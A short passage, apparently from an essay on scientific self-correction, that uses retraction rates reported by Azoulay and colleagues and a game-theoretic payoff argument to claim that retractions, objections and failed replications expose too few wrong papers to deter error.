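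Retraction is also too rare to deter many people. When Azoulay and colleagues wrote, journals retracted about one paper in 10,000, although the rate was rising. They had taken just over three years on average to withdraw the papers with invalid results. If one paper in ten is wrong, journals were retracting at most about one wrong paper in 1,000. Even if retractions are now twenty times as common, that is at most about one in 50. Critics also expose errors by publishing objections or failing to repeat a result. But with the payoffs in the game's table, a rival has reason to keep checking only if retractions, objections and failed replications together expose at least one wrong paper in ten.
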